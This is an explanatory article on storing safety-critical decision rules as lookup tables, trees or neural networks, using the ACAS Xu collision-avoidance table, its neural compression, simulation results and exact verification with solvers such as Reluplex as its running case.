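# Choosing Lookup Tables, Decision Trees or Other Verifiable Models over Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

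## Tables, trees and networks, and what it means to check one exactly

Many safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill people or destroy equipment, rely on a small decision rule that takes a few measurements and returns an action, such as braking or turning left. Engineers used to write these rules by hand. Now a computer often works them out, by optimization or by learning from examples, and engineers have to choose how to store the result. Neural networks are popular because they are compact and accurate. A lookup table or decision tree may need far more memory for the same rule, but a fairly simple program can check its cases one by one and confirm that each is right. Whether that advantage justifies the extra memory depends on what each kind of model stores.

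### Four ways to store a decision

A lookup table stores an output for every point on a fixed grid of inputs. Measurements rarely fall exactly on the grid, so every table needs a rule for inputs between grid points. Nearest-neighbour lookup uses the entry at the closest grid point, while interpolation blends the entries around the measurement.

A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of threshold tests. Each internal node stores which input to test, a threshold, and links to two more nodes; each leaf, or end node, stores an output. Evaluation starts at the root, goes left if the tested input is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, and returns the value at the leaf it reaches (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*). Each test splits the range of one input in two, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a rectangular box,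 and the boxes together cover the input space without overlapping. Some trees test a weighted sum of several inputs instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls these splits oblique and single-input splits axis-aligned, and notes that axis-aligned trees may need to be deeper to capture a complicated relationship.

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees or lets them vote. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a random forest as a set of trees trained independently, each on a random subset of the inputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. An ensemble stores the same kinds of data as a single tree, but an input lands in one leaf of every tree, and boxes from different trees overlap. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) therefore works with combinations of leaves,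 since the output is fixed only while the combination stays the same.

A ReLU network stores numbers called weights and biases. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a layer's output as ReLU(W × V + B), where V holds the previous layer's values, W the weights, B the biases, and ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Over any range of inputs where no unit switches between zero and positive output, the network computes a single linear formula, so the whole function consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The main difference from a table is that no single stored number belongs to a particular case.

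### One braking rule in every form

Take the rule "brake when the distance to the obstacle in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second". Speeds from 1 to 10 in steps of 1 and distances from 2 to 20 in steps of 2 make a 10 by 10 grid.

The lookup table has 100 cells, of which 45 contain "brake" and 55 contain "coast".

An axis-aligned tree can cut only horizontally and vertically, but the boundary of this rule is slanted. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg point out in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that such a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. The following tree works for this rule: if the speed is at most 1, coast; otherwise, if the distance is at most 2, brake; otherwise, if the speed is at most 2, coast; otherwise, if the distance is at most 4, brake; and so on, up to a distance of 18. It has 18 tests and 19 leaves, and no axis-aligned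 tree can use fewer. The right output is "coast" in the ten cells where the distance is exactly twice the speed, but any box that contains two of those cells also contains a braking cell, so each needs its own leaf. For the same reason, the nine braking cells just across the line each need their own leaf.

An ensemble can use 18 trees with one test each. Nine test whether the speed exceeds 1, 2, and so on up to 9, and each adds 1 to the total if it does. The other nine test whether the distance exceeds 2, 4, and so on up to 18, and each subtracts 1 if it does. The total is positive in exactly the braking cells.

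A single linear unit computes 2 × speed − distance and brakes when the result is positive. It stores two weights and a bias of zero, and it represents the boundary exactly, both on and between the grid points. At a speed of 2.4 and a distance of 4.4, the unit brakes, as the rule requires. The table wrongly coasts, because its entry for the nearest grid point, speed 2 and distance 4, is "coast". The staircase tree and the ensemble make the same mistake.

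Refining the grid reduces such mistakes, at a cost that differs a good deal between the forms:

| Form | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 cells | 400 cells |
| Axis-aligned tree | 18 tests, 19 leaves | 38 tests, 39 leaves |
| Ensemble of one-test trees | 18 trees | 38 trees |
| One linear unit | 2 weights, 1 bias | 2 weights, 1 bias |

The example favours the network because linear units are best at representing straight lines. If the rule had been "brake below 10 metres", a tree would need only one test. If the rule forbade braking in a single cell in the middle of the braking region, only one table entry would have to change, but a single linear unit could not represent the rule.

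Suppose someone wants to verify that the output is always "brake" at a speed of 8 or more and a distance of 6 or less. They can read nine cells of the table, or find the leaves of the tree whose boxes touch that region. There are three such leaves, and all of them output "brake", which proves the property for every speed and distance in the region, including those between grid points. Chen and colleagues show that for a single tree, the time this kind of check takes grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

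The ensemble is harder to check because no single tree determines the output. Eighteen trees with two leaves each have 2^18, or 262,144, combinations of leaves, but only 100 can occur because, for example, no speed is both above 5 and not above 3. This case can be checked without listing the combinations. In the region, the speed trees add at least 7 and the distance trees subtract at most 2, so the total is at least 5. In general, however, the checker has to work out which combinations are possible. Chen and colleagues note that exact checking of ensembles is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case.

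For the linear unit, one evaluation is enough. The quantity 2 × speed − distance is smallest at the corner where the speed is 8 and the distance is 6. Its value there is 10, so it is positive throughout the region. One evaluation is not enough for a network with many units, because its function bends inside the region and its lowest point may lie anywhere along a bend. A naive checker would examine every on-off pattern of the units separately, up to 2^n cases for n units. Faster solvers have to avoid most of that work.

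### Soundness, completeness and the loop

All of these checks were exact. Exact verification either proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set or finds an input that violates it. If the property had been "at a distance of 6 or less, the output is always 'brake'", the check would have found a counterexample, such as speed 1 and distance 2. Passing a million tests does not prove a property unless the tests cover every input in the set.

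The annual competition for neural network verifiers scores tools by this definition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

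That penalty applies to failures of soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as the guarantee that a verdict of "false" is always correct and rests on a real counterexample. Exact verification needs both soundness and completeness.

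A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. Suppose two units in a network compute the same quantity, between 0 and 10, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit can conclude only that the output lies between −10 and 10, so it cannot determine whether the output stays below 1. *FAME* (2026) calls this the "don't know" state. It is a safe failure, but it gives the engineer neither a proof nor a counterexample.

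Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every operation. Ladner and colleagues describe how this caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its condition exactly, but the organizers say that for inputs very close to the edge of a property, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network. A table of stored decisions is much less exposed to rounding problems, because its only arithmetic is finding the nearest cell.

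The braking properties above are open-loop properties, which are conditions on a model's output for a single input. A closed-loop property, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", is a condition on the whole system over time as the model repeatedly steers a physical process. Even a rule this simple can satisfy its open-loop properties and still violate a closed-loop one. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake 20 metres from the obstacle, on a wet road that limits deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle, even though every open-loop property proved above still holds.

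### The running case: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in the ACAS X family. TCAS, the older system that large airliners carry, consists of hand-written if-then rules, which ACAS X replaces with a table of numbers. ACAS Xu can issue both climb-or-descend and turn advisories. Its horizontal logic, which commands turns, has become the standard test case for verified decision logic.

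Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven state variables that the horizontal logic takes as input. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder from the nose of the aircraft under control (the ownship), the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which reduces all the altitude information to one number. The seventh is the previous advisory, which lets the logic avoid switching advisories every second. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

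The numbers in the table come from a Markov decision process, a model of a situation that unfolds in steps. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost or reward for what happens. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), ACAS X assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision and small costs to disturbing the pilot with an advisory, reversing an advisory or strengthening one. The probabilities allow for intruders manoeuvring unpredictably and pilots responding late.

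Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards from the moment of possible collision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.01. One step before the possible collision, if the ownship turns, it still collides with probability 0.1, so the expected cost of turning is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. If it does nothing, it collides with probability 0.6, so the expected cost is 0.6. The table records both numbers. The smaller one, 0.11, becomes the cost of being in that state, and the procedure uses it to calculate the costs for the states one step earlier. The procedure therefore accounts for every possible trajectory without listing any of them. For the vertical logic of 2012, the whole computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, though there were more possible trajectories than particles in the universe.

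The finished table holds one score per advisory for every state on the grid, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The best score is the highest in publications that use rewards and the lowest in those that use costs. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the lookup as nearest-neighbour, meaning that the system rounds the measured state to the closest grid point and reads the scores there. Julian and colleagues describe it the same way. Katz, Moss and colleagues, in their 2025 survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give interpolation between neighbouring points as the method for the ACAS X family in general. The difference matters for proof because, under nearest-neighbour lookup, the only cases that can arise are those in the table.

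When sensor noise makes the intruder's position uncertain, the system averages each advisory's scores across several plausible states, weighted by probability, and picks the advisory with the highest average. That advisory need not be the best one in any of the states. Suppose two states are equally likely. Left scores 10, right 0 and straight ahead 9 in the first, while left scores 0, right 10 and straight ahead 9 in the second. Straight ahead wins with an average of 9, against 5 each for left and right. So even an exhaustive check of the best advisory in each cell covers decisions made from a known state, but not necessarily those made from averaged scores.

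A table that anyone can check may still contain actions that no one would have predicted. In a simplified version of the vertical logic, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch in the alerting region where the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and the best action is to wait, because a short delay will show which aircraft will end up on top. Many people who had worked on TCAS for years found this surprising.

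### What a proof leaves open

A typical property of ACAS Xu is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved this open-loop property, along with several others, for neural networks trained to imitate the table. Such a result can fall short in two ways.

The property being checked may itself be wrong. Katz and colleagues also tested the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their solver found violations in 35 networks, but inspection showed that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues later checked ten properties from the same work against the ACAS Xu tables, which the networks were meant to copy. Four of the ten fail for at least one value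 of the previous advisory, so a network that satisfied all ten everywhere would have to differ from the tables.

Decisions that are good individually may still add up to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the networks in a closed loop with a model of two aircraft in flight. Their assumptions all favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. In one such encounter, the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path.

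This is strong evidence, because a concrete collision under ideal conditions is convincing without statistics. It counts against those networks, not against open-loop proofs in general, which remain useful for catching plainly wrong advisories. But a closed-loop proof would hold only for the assumed sensors, pilots and intruders.

Regulators require more than a proof about the model. According to the survey by Katz and colleagues, standards bodies first publish the required performance and the logic itself, and authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration then require each manufacturer to demonstrate that its equipment complies and is safe as installed. A table suits this process well because the authority can certify it once and manufacturers can later load a new version without changing the code. But certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so designers want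 logic that runs on units already certified. Julian and colleagues estimate that those units could comfortably hold about 120 megabytes, while the ACAS Xu table takes more than 2 gigabytes.

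## What neural compression of the collision-avoidance table gains

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. Engineers downsample this output by deleting grid points where the scores change smoothly, which makes it 180 times smaller. Julian and colleagues start from the downsampled version and call it the original table. It has 120 million grid points with five scores each, so it holds 600 million numbers and takes up about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They wanted to compress it to less than 120 megabytes.

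Avionics computers have more memory now, but the ACAS Xu tables can still be too large for them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, while the tables need at least 4 gigabytes.

### Simpler ways to shrink the table

An earlier project on the airliner version of ACAS X found that two bytes per score were enough, but this only halves the table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) tried to exploit repetition in the table. Its "origami" method cuts the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and next advisory. It subtracts an offset from each, then keeps a single copy of any that differ by no more than a set tolerance. A table for left turns can also serve for right turns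 if the geometry is mirrored.

The 2018 paper tested standard machine-learning methods. Linear regression, which fits one weighted sum of the inputs to each score, had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the spread of the scores. Decision trees did much better. Each leaf stored the average scores of the grid points in its box, and a limit on depth kept the tree small. The table below compares these methods with the neural network. In the table, an error is a grid point where the compressed form gives a different best advisory from the original.

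| Form | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, 15 distinct tables | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Origami, 8 distinct tables | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| Origami, 7 distinct tables | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| Origami, 1 distinct table | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.02% |

Origami is very faithful, but at 492.6 megabytes it is four times the target size. The largest trees matched or beat the network's accuracy, but they were also too big. The network is the only form in the table that is both small and fairly accurate, and it is a thousand times smaller than the original.

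The comparison with trees shows only that ordinary regression trees compress this table badly, not that every branching structure does. The tree-building algorithm chose tests that reduced the variation of scores within each box, which did not particularly favor preserving the best advisory. The network's training did favor it, which made a large difference. Each leaf also had to hold five scores. Boniol and colleagues later used binary decision diagrams to store only the advisories, without errors, in under 3 megabytes per previous advisory.

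### Why squared error changes the advisory

The network has seven inputs (one for each state variable), six hidden layers, and five outputs (one for each advisory's score). Its roughly 600,000 weights and biases take up 2.4 megabytes. Training took four days on four graphics processors. Julian and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same 120 million grid points, since the aim was to copy a finite table. This would be a mistake in most machine learning, where the aim is to do well on unseen cases.

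Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The usual loss for numerical outputs is the mean squared error, but it works badly here because the best two advisories often have similar scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak left turn scores 10 and a weak right turn scores 9. If the network outputs 9.4 for left and 9.6 for right, the aircraft turns the wrong way. If it outputs 10.6 and 8.4, the aircraft correctly turns left. Every output is off by 0.6, so the mean squared error is the same in both cases, even though only the first changes the advisory.

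Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates any other score. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times the multiplier for the others, because there are four others. In the example, the first pair of outputs now receives a much larger penalty than the second.

Where the table advises a turn, the network trained on plain squared error gave the same advisory 72 to 74% of the time, depending on the turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90 and 94%, still well below the overall accuracy of 98%. If the error is 6 to 10% on turns but only 2% overall, turns can make up at most about a third of the grid. The overall accuracy is therefore high partly because "clear of conflict" is common and easy to learn. Even an overall error of 2.02% means that the network's advisory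 differs from the table's at about 2.4 million of the 120 million grid points.

A network that output only the advisory would have avoided the problem of close scores, but ACAS Xu needs the scores to average them when the intruder's position is uncertain and to combine them when there are several intruders. The network preserves the ranking of advisories much less well than the top-ranked advisory. In the 2016 tests, the best two advisories, or their order, changed in 23.83% of states, compared with 7.33% for the most faithful origami table. The 2% error rate applies to decisions about one intruder in a known position. Averaged scores could produce more errors or fewer, and the only evidence on them comes from simulations with sensor noise.

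### Making the network fast enough

A table lookup involves almost no arithmetic, while the large network needs hundreds of thousands of multiplications. Each evaluation of the network took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and computing an advisory with it took 50 times as long as with the table. The system has to choose an advisory every second for up to 30 intruders, with several possible positions for each, which can require hundreds of evaluations per second on an old, slow processor.

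Julian and colleagues first tried pruning the network by removing the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retraining the rest. The error rate had doubled by the time they had removed 60% of the connections, whereas other researchers had removed 90% from image-recognition networks without harm. The speed-up from removing 60% would also have been far too small.

Splitting the network worked better. Nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, combined with the five previous advisories, give 45 cases. Each case has its own network with six layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for any state, so the computation shrinks about 50-fold while the total memory stays about the same. The 45 networks took 0.97 times as long as the table.

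Boniol and colleagues got a very different ratio on a desktop computer in 2026. Table lookups averaged 123 microseconds and network evaluations 1.6 microseconds, which would make the networks almost 80 times faster. The networks could plausibly be faster, since random access to a table of nearly a gigabyte can be slow. But the exact ratio may be unreliable, because the shortest network time was 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications involved. On the BeagleBone Green, a small embedded board, the networks averaged 514 microseconds, and the table did not fit in memory.

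### Near-collisions in simulation

Agreement with the table measures safety only indirectly. Julian and colleagues also simulated encounters between aircraft, with varied geometries and sensor noise, and counted four kinds of event. The most serious is a near mid-air collision. An alert is any encounter in which the system advises a turn. A reversal is a switch from one turning direction to the other, and a split is a series of turn advisories interrupted by "clear of conflict".

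They ran one set of simulations with 1.5 million encounters and a second with 10 million. They changed the table in between to reduce splits, so the two sets are not comparable.

| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 million encounters** | | | | |
| Original table | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | not measured |
| One large network | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | not measured |
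| **10 million encounters** | | | | |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| 45 networks, penalty removed | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| 45 networks, online costs in training | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first attempt with small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues traced this to two features of the scores.

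One difficulty for the network was a sudden drop in the table's scores. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" so that the system does not end an alert too early. The score drops by at least 15 points at the edge of this region, even when the intruder is far away. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can represent the drop only as a very steep slope, and fitting that slope uses up capacity and causes errors elsewhere.

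A short formula gives the region exactly. If r is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and w is its relative velocity, the closest approach happens at time t = −(r · w)/|w|², when the separation is |r + tw|. Two aircraft 10,000 feet apart, flying straight at each other at 500 feet per second each, have t = 10 seconds and a separation of zero, so the penalty applies. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and subtracted it from the network's output afterwards.

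The other feature was online costs, which are adjustments ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight. For example, after a strong turn it lowers the scores of weak turns and "clear of conflict". Suppose, again with invented figures, that the table has 10 for a weak left turn and 9.5 for a strong one. Subtracting 1 from the weak turn makes the strong turn win. But the asymmetric loss, which was the remedy for close scores, tends to widen the winner's lead in the network's output. If the network outputs 10.4 and 9.1, the weak turn still wins after the subtraction, by 9.4 to 9.1. Julian and colleagues fixed this by applying the online costs first and using the resulting winner as the "best advisory" in the loss.

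After both changes, the networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, 1.451 per 10,000 encounters against 1.472. Reversals were 16% more common and splits 17% less common. The difference in near-collisions is too small to show that the networks are safer. If every encounter counted equally, the rates would correspond to 1,451 and 1,472 near-collisions, and counts of that size vary by about 38 from chance alone. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the encounters have different weights, or smaller, because both systems faced the same ones. The paper gives no error bars. The simulations support the conclusion that the final networks perform about as well as the table.

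They support this only for the encounters simulated. The 2016 paper notes that its encounter set focuses on near misses, and that the drop in alerts might not hold for a wider range of encounters. Even very large samples can also miss rare failures. Bak and Tran, whose directed search found collisions for the public ACAS Xu networks, also tried random simulation without sensor noise. When the aircraft's relative altitude was changing, they found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million random encounters, so most batches of that size would have contained none.

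### How a copy can beat the original

A network trained to copy a table can do better than the table. The table's scores are correct under the model only at the grid points, and nearest-neighbour lookup reuses them for everything in between. The network's scores change smoothly between those points, so they may be closer to what dynamic programming would have produced on a finer grid. The linear unit in the braking example outperformed its table for the same reason.

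These small differences can grow during an encounter. In one example from 2016, both systems advise a left turn, but the network advises it earlier. The aircraft using the table turns too late, reverses its turn to try to pass behind the intruder, and has a near-collision, while the aircraft using the network passes in front. In a 2018 example, the network alerts seven seconds before the table.

Smoothness is probably not the whole explanation, though. The origami table with seven distinct parts also had fewer near-collisions (1.296 per 10,000) than the original, despite getting the best advisory wrong in 6% of states. It achieved this by alerting in 65% of encounters, compared with 55% for the original. A cruder copy can therefore look safer just because it is more cautious. The large network is better evidence for smoothness because it alerted less often than the table. But both papers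 compare the network with nearest-neighbour lookup, and a table that interpolated between grid points might capture some of the same benefit.

Between grid points, the network improves on the table by giving different outputs, which also complicates certification. If regulators define correct behaviour by the table and its lookup rule, every such improvement counts as an error.

### Agreement with the 2020 tables

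Boniol and colleagues tested how well the networks reproduce the tables in the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020. They used the 45 public networks that Katz and colleagues described in 2017, each with six layers of 50 units. They picked one network for each previous advisory and compared it with the table point by point. They separated the states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

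| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" | Agreement on turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Agreement on turns is far below the 90 to 94% in the 2018 paper. Boniol and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a systematic weakness where correct behaviour matters most. However, the networks almost certainly did not learn from the tables used in the test, so the low agreement is less direct evidence for that conclusion than it would be if they had.

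The grid sizes show this. The 2020 tables have 10 values for the time until loss of vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds. That is 8,979,984 states for each value of the time, or about 90 million per previous advisory. The public networks use nine values of the time: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For the other inputs, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses grid values obtained from the system's developers, which give 2,662,704 combinations for one network. Multiplied by the 45 networks, this comes to 119.8 million, which matches the 120 million grid points of the table that Julian and colleagues compressed. The 2020 tables have about 449 million.

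The older grid also can't be made just by removing points from the newer one. Since 2,662,704 is a multiple of 41 × 41, the older grid must have had at least 41 values for each of two inputs, or at least 1,681 for one. The newer grid has 41 values for distance and fewer for every other input. The dates also suggest that the grids differ in more than size, since the networks existed more than three years before the standard appeared, and Julian and colleagues had already revised the scores once during their work.

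So the low agreement on turns reflects both the networks' copying errors and changes in the logic. If the developers moved the boundary between a weak and a strong turn after 2017, a perfect copy of the old table would fail the test near that boundary. Agreement would fall most on turns, because they occupy narrower regions with more boundaries.

The way the networks were tested may have lowered the figures further. Boniol and colleagues chose the "first network" for each previous advisory, which in the usual numbering handles only encounters with no vertical separation. They do not say whether they tested it only on such encounters. If they used the whole table, they tested each network on many states that other networks are meant to handle. They also do not mention adding the "clear of conflict" penalty back to the outputs, which would matter if the networks were trained on data without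 it. But a missing penalty cannot explain the lowest agreement on turns, which is for network 1, because that network appears to be the one for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", where the penalty never applies.

Another weakness of the comparison with 2018 is that the 90 to 94% came from the single large network. The 2018 paper gives no such breakdown for the 45 small networks, so their smaller size could explain some of the gap.

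The test does establish that nobody should use the public networks as a substitute for the 2020 tables. It also shows how misleading an overall average can be. If 95% of states were "clear of conflict", a network that was right on 98% of those and 60% of the rest would still score 96% overall. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested networks on the same tables, which were simplified by fixing both speeds. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, but this figure doesn't separate turns from the rest. They also cite overall agreement of 95.4% and 95.8% for two networks from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). These figures are hard to use because overall rates this high are compatible with either 60% or 94% agreement on turns.

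Disagreement also does not measure danger. A strong left turn in place of a weak one counts the same in this test as no turn at all, although the stronger turn may be harmless and the missing turn fatal. To find out how well small networks can copy the current logic, someone would have to train them on the 2020 tables, test them on the same tables, and report each kind of wrong advisory separately.

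## What a solver must do to prove a property of the network

Comparing a network with its table checks it only at the grid points. The network also gives advisories when the aircraft is between those points, so a claim about every input in a region needs a proof. The amount of computation the proof takes depends mostly on how many units could be on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

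### Why the cases multiply

Once a solver has fixed each unit as on (giving a positive output) or off, standard methods can check the property quickly. The difficulty is that n undecided units can have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Each public ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns.

No known algorithm avoids this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by building networks that encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". If 1 means true and 0 means false, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) gives 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each clause takes one ReLU unit, and "not a" is 1 − a. The network adds up the results, so with n clauses its output reaches n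 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n could solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1, because otherwise setting a, b and c to one third each would count as true. The paper's printed formula for this step does not exclude any input between 0 and 1, but the step is easy to repair. For example, the property can require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

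This result concerns the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

### Splitting cases and pruning them

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, which is the distance of x from zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2. The simplest method checks all four combinations:

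| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | None | – |
| On | Off | Above 0, up to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Off | On | From −1 to just below 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Bounds make some of this work unnecessary. Before splitting, the solver computes that the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 3. That bound is too loose to prove the property, so the solver splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x is positive, which forces the second unit off and leaves an output of at most 2. If it is off, x is at most 0, and the output is at most 1. The solver therefore checks two cases instead of four. If x had been between 0.5 and 2, the bounds would have shown, without a split, that the first unit is on and the second is off.

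In larger networks, each decision tightens the bounds on later units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units in an ACAS Xu network was often enough to settle all the others.

Their solver, Reluplex, also puts off splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input. In the two-unit network, suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, raises the output to 0.5, and sets the first unit's output to 0.5 to match. That unit's incoming sum is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and then raises the input x to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so no split is necessary. In the ACAS Xu tests, the solver split on a unit only after five attempts to repair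 it.

Larger input regions leave more units undecided. Katz and colleagues tested whether an advisory stayed the same when every input changed by up to a given amount. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple questions about ACAS Xu, with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Gurobi quickly solved the questions that required no splitting and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

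Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties. In these networks, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score. Distances below are in feet and speeds in feet per second.

| | Required output | Input region | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Intruder beyond 55,947 and no faster than 60; ownship at least 1,145 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
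| 2 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | Same as 1 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3 | Not "clear of conflict" | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ahead, nearly head-on; ownship at least 980, intruder at least 960 | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Not "clear of conflict" | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ahead, same heading; ownship at least 1,000, intruder 700–800 | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Strong right | Intruder 250–400 away, ahead to the left, heading nearly opposite; speeds up to 400 | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
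| 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Intruder 12,000–62,000 away, at least 40° off the nose, heading nearly opposite | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | No strong turn | All distances, angles and speeds | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Intruder behind to the right, similar heading; speeds at least 600 | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Strong left | Intruder 2,000–7,000 away, ahead to the right, heading nearly opposite; speeds up to 150 | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
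| 10 | "Clear of conflict" | Intruder 36,000–60,760 away, at least 40° to the left, heading nearly opposite; ownship at least 900, intruder at least 600 | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total, not counting the five that timed out. Reluplex made about three million splits, far fewer than 2^300. Property 7 was among the hardest because it covers every input its network can receive.

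### The same benchmark in 2026

The competition now uses 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other properties on one network. The time limit is 116 seconds per task. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) each solved every task, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Vibecheck took at most 18.1 seconds on any task and about ten minutes in total. Reluplex had timed out on property 7. If the tasks follow the order of the properties, α,β-CROWN refuted it in 0.37 seconds.

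Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from better hardware, as the three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Developers have also had years to tune their tools to these networks. But the algorithms clearly matter too, since a deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and computed bounds but never split cases solved only half of the tasks.

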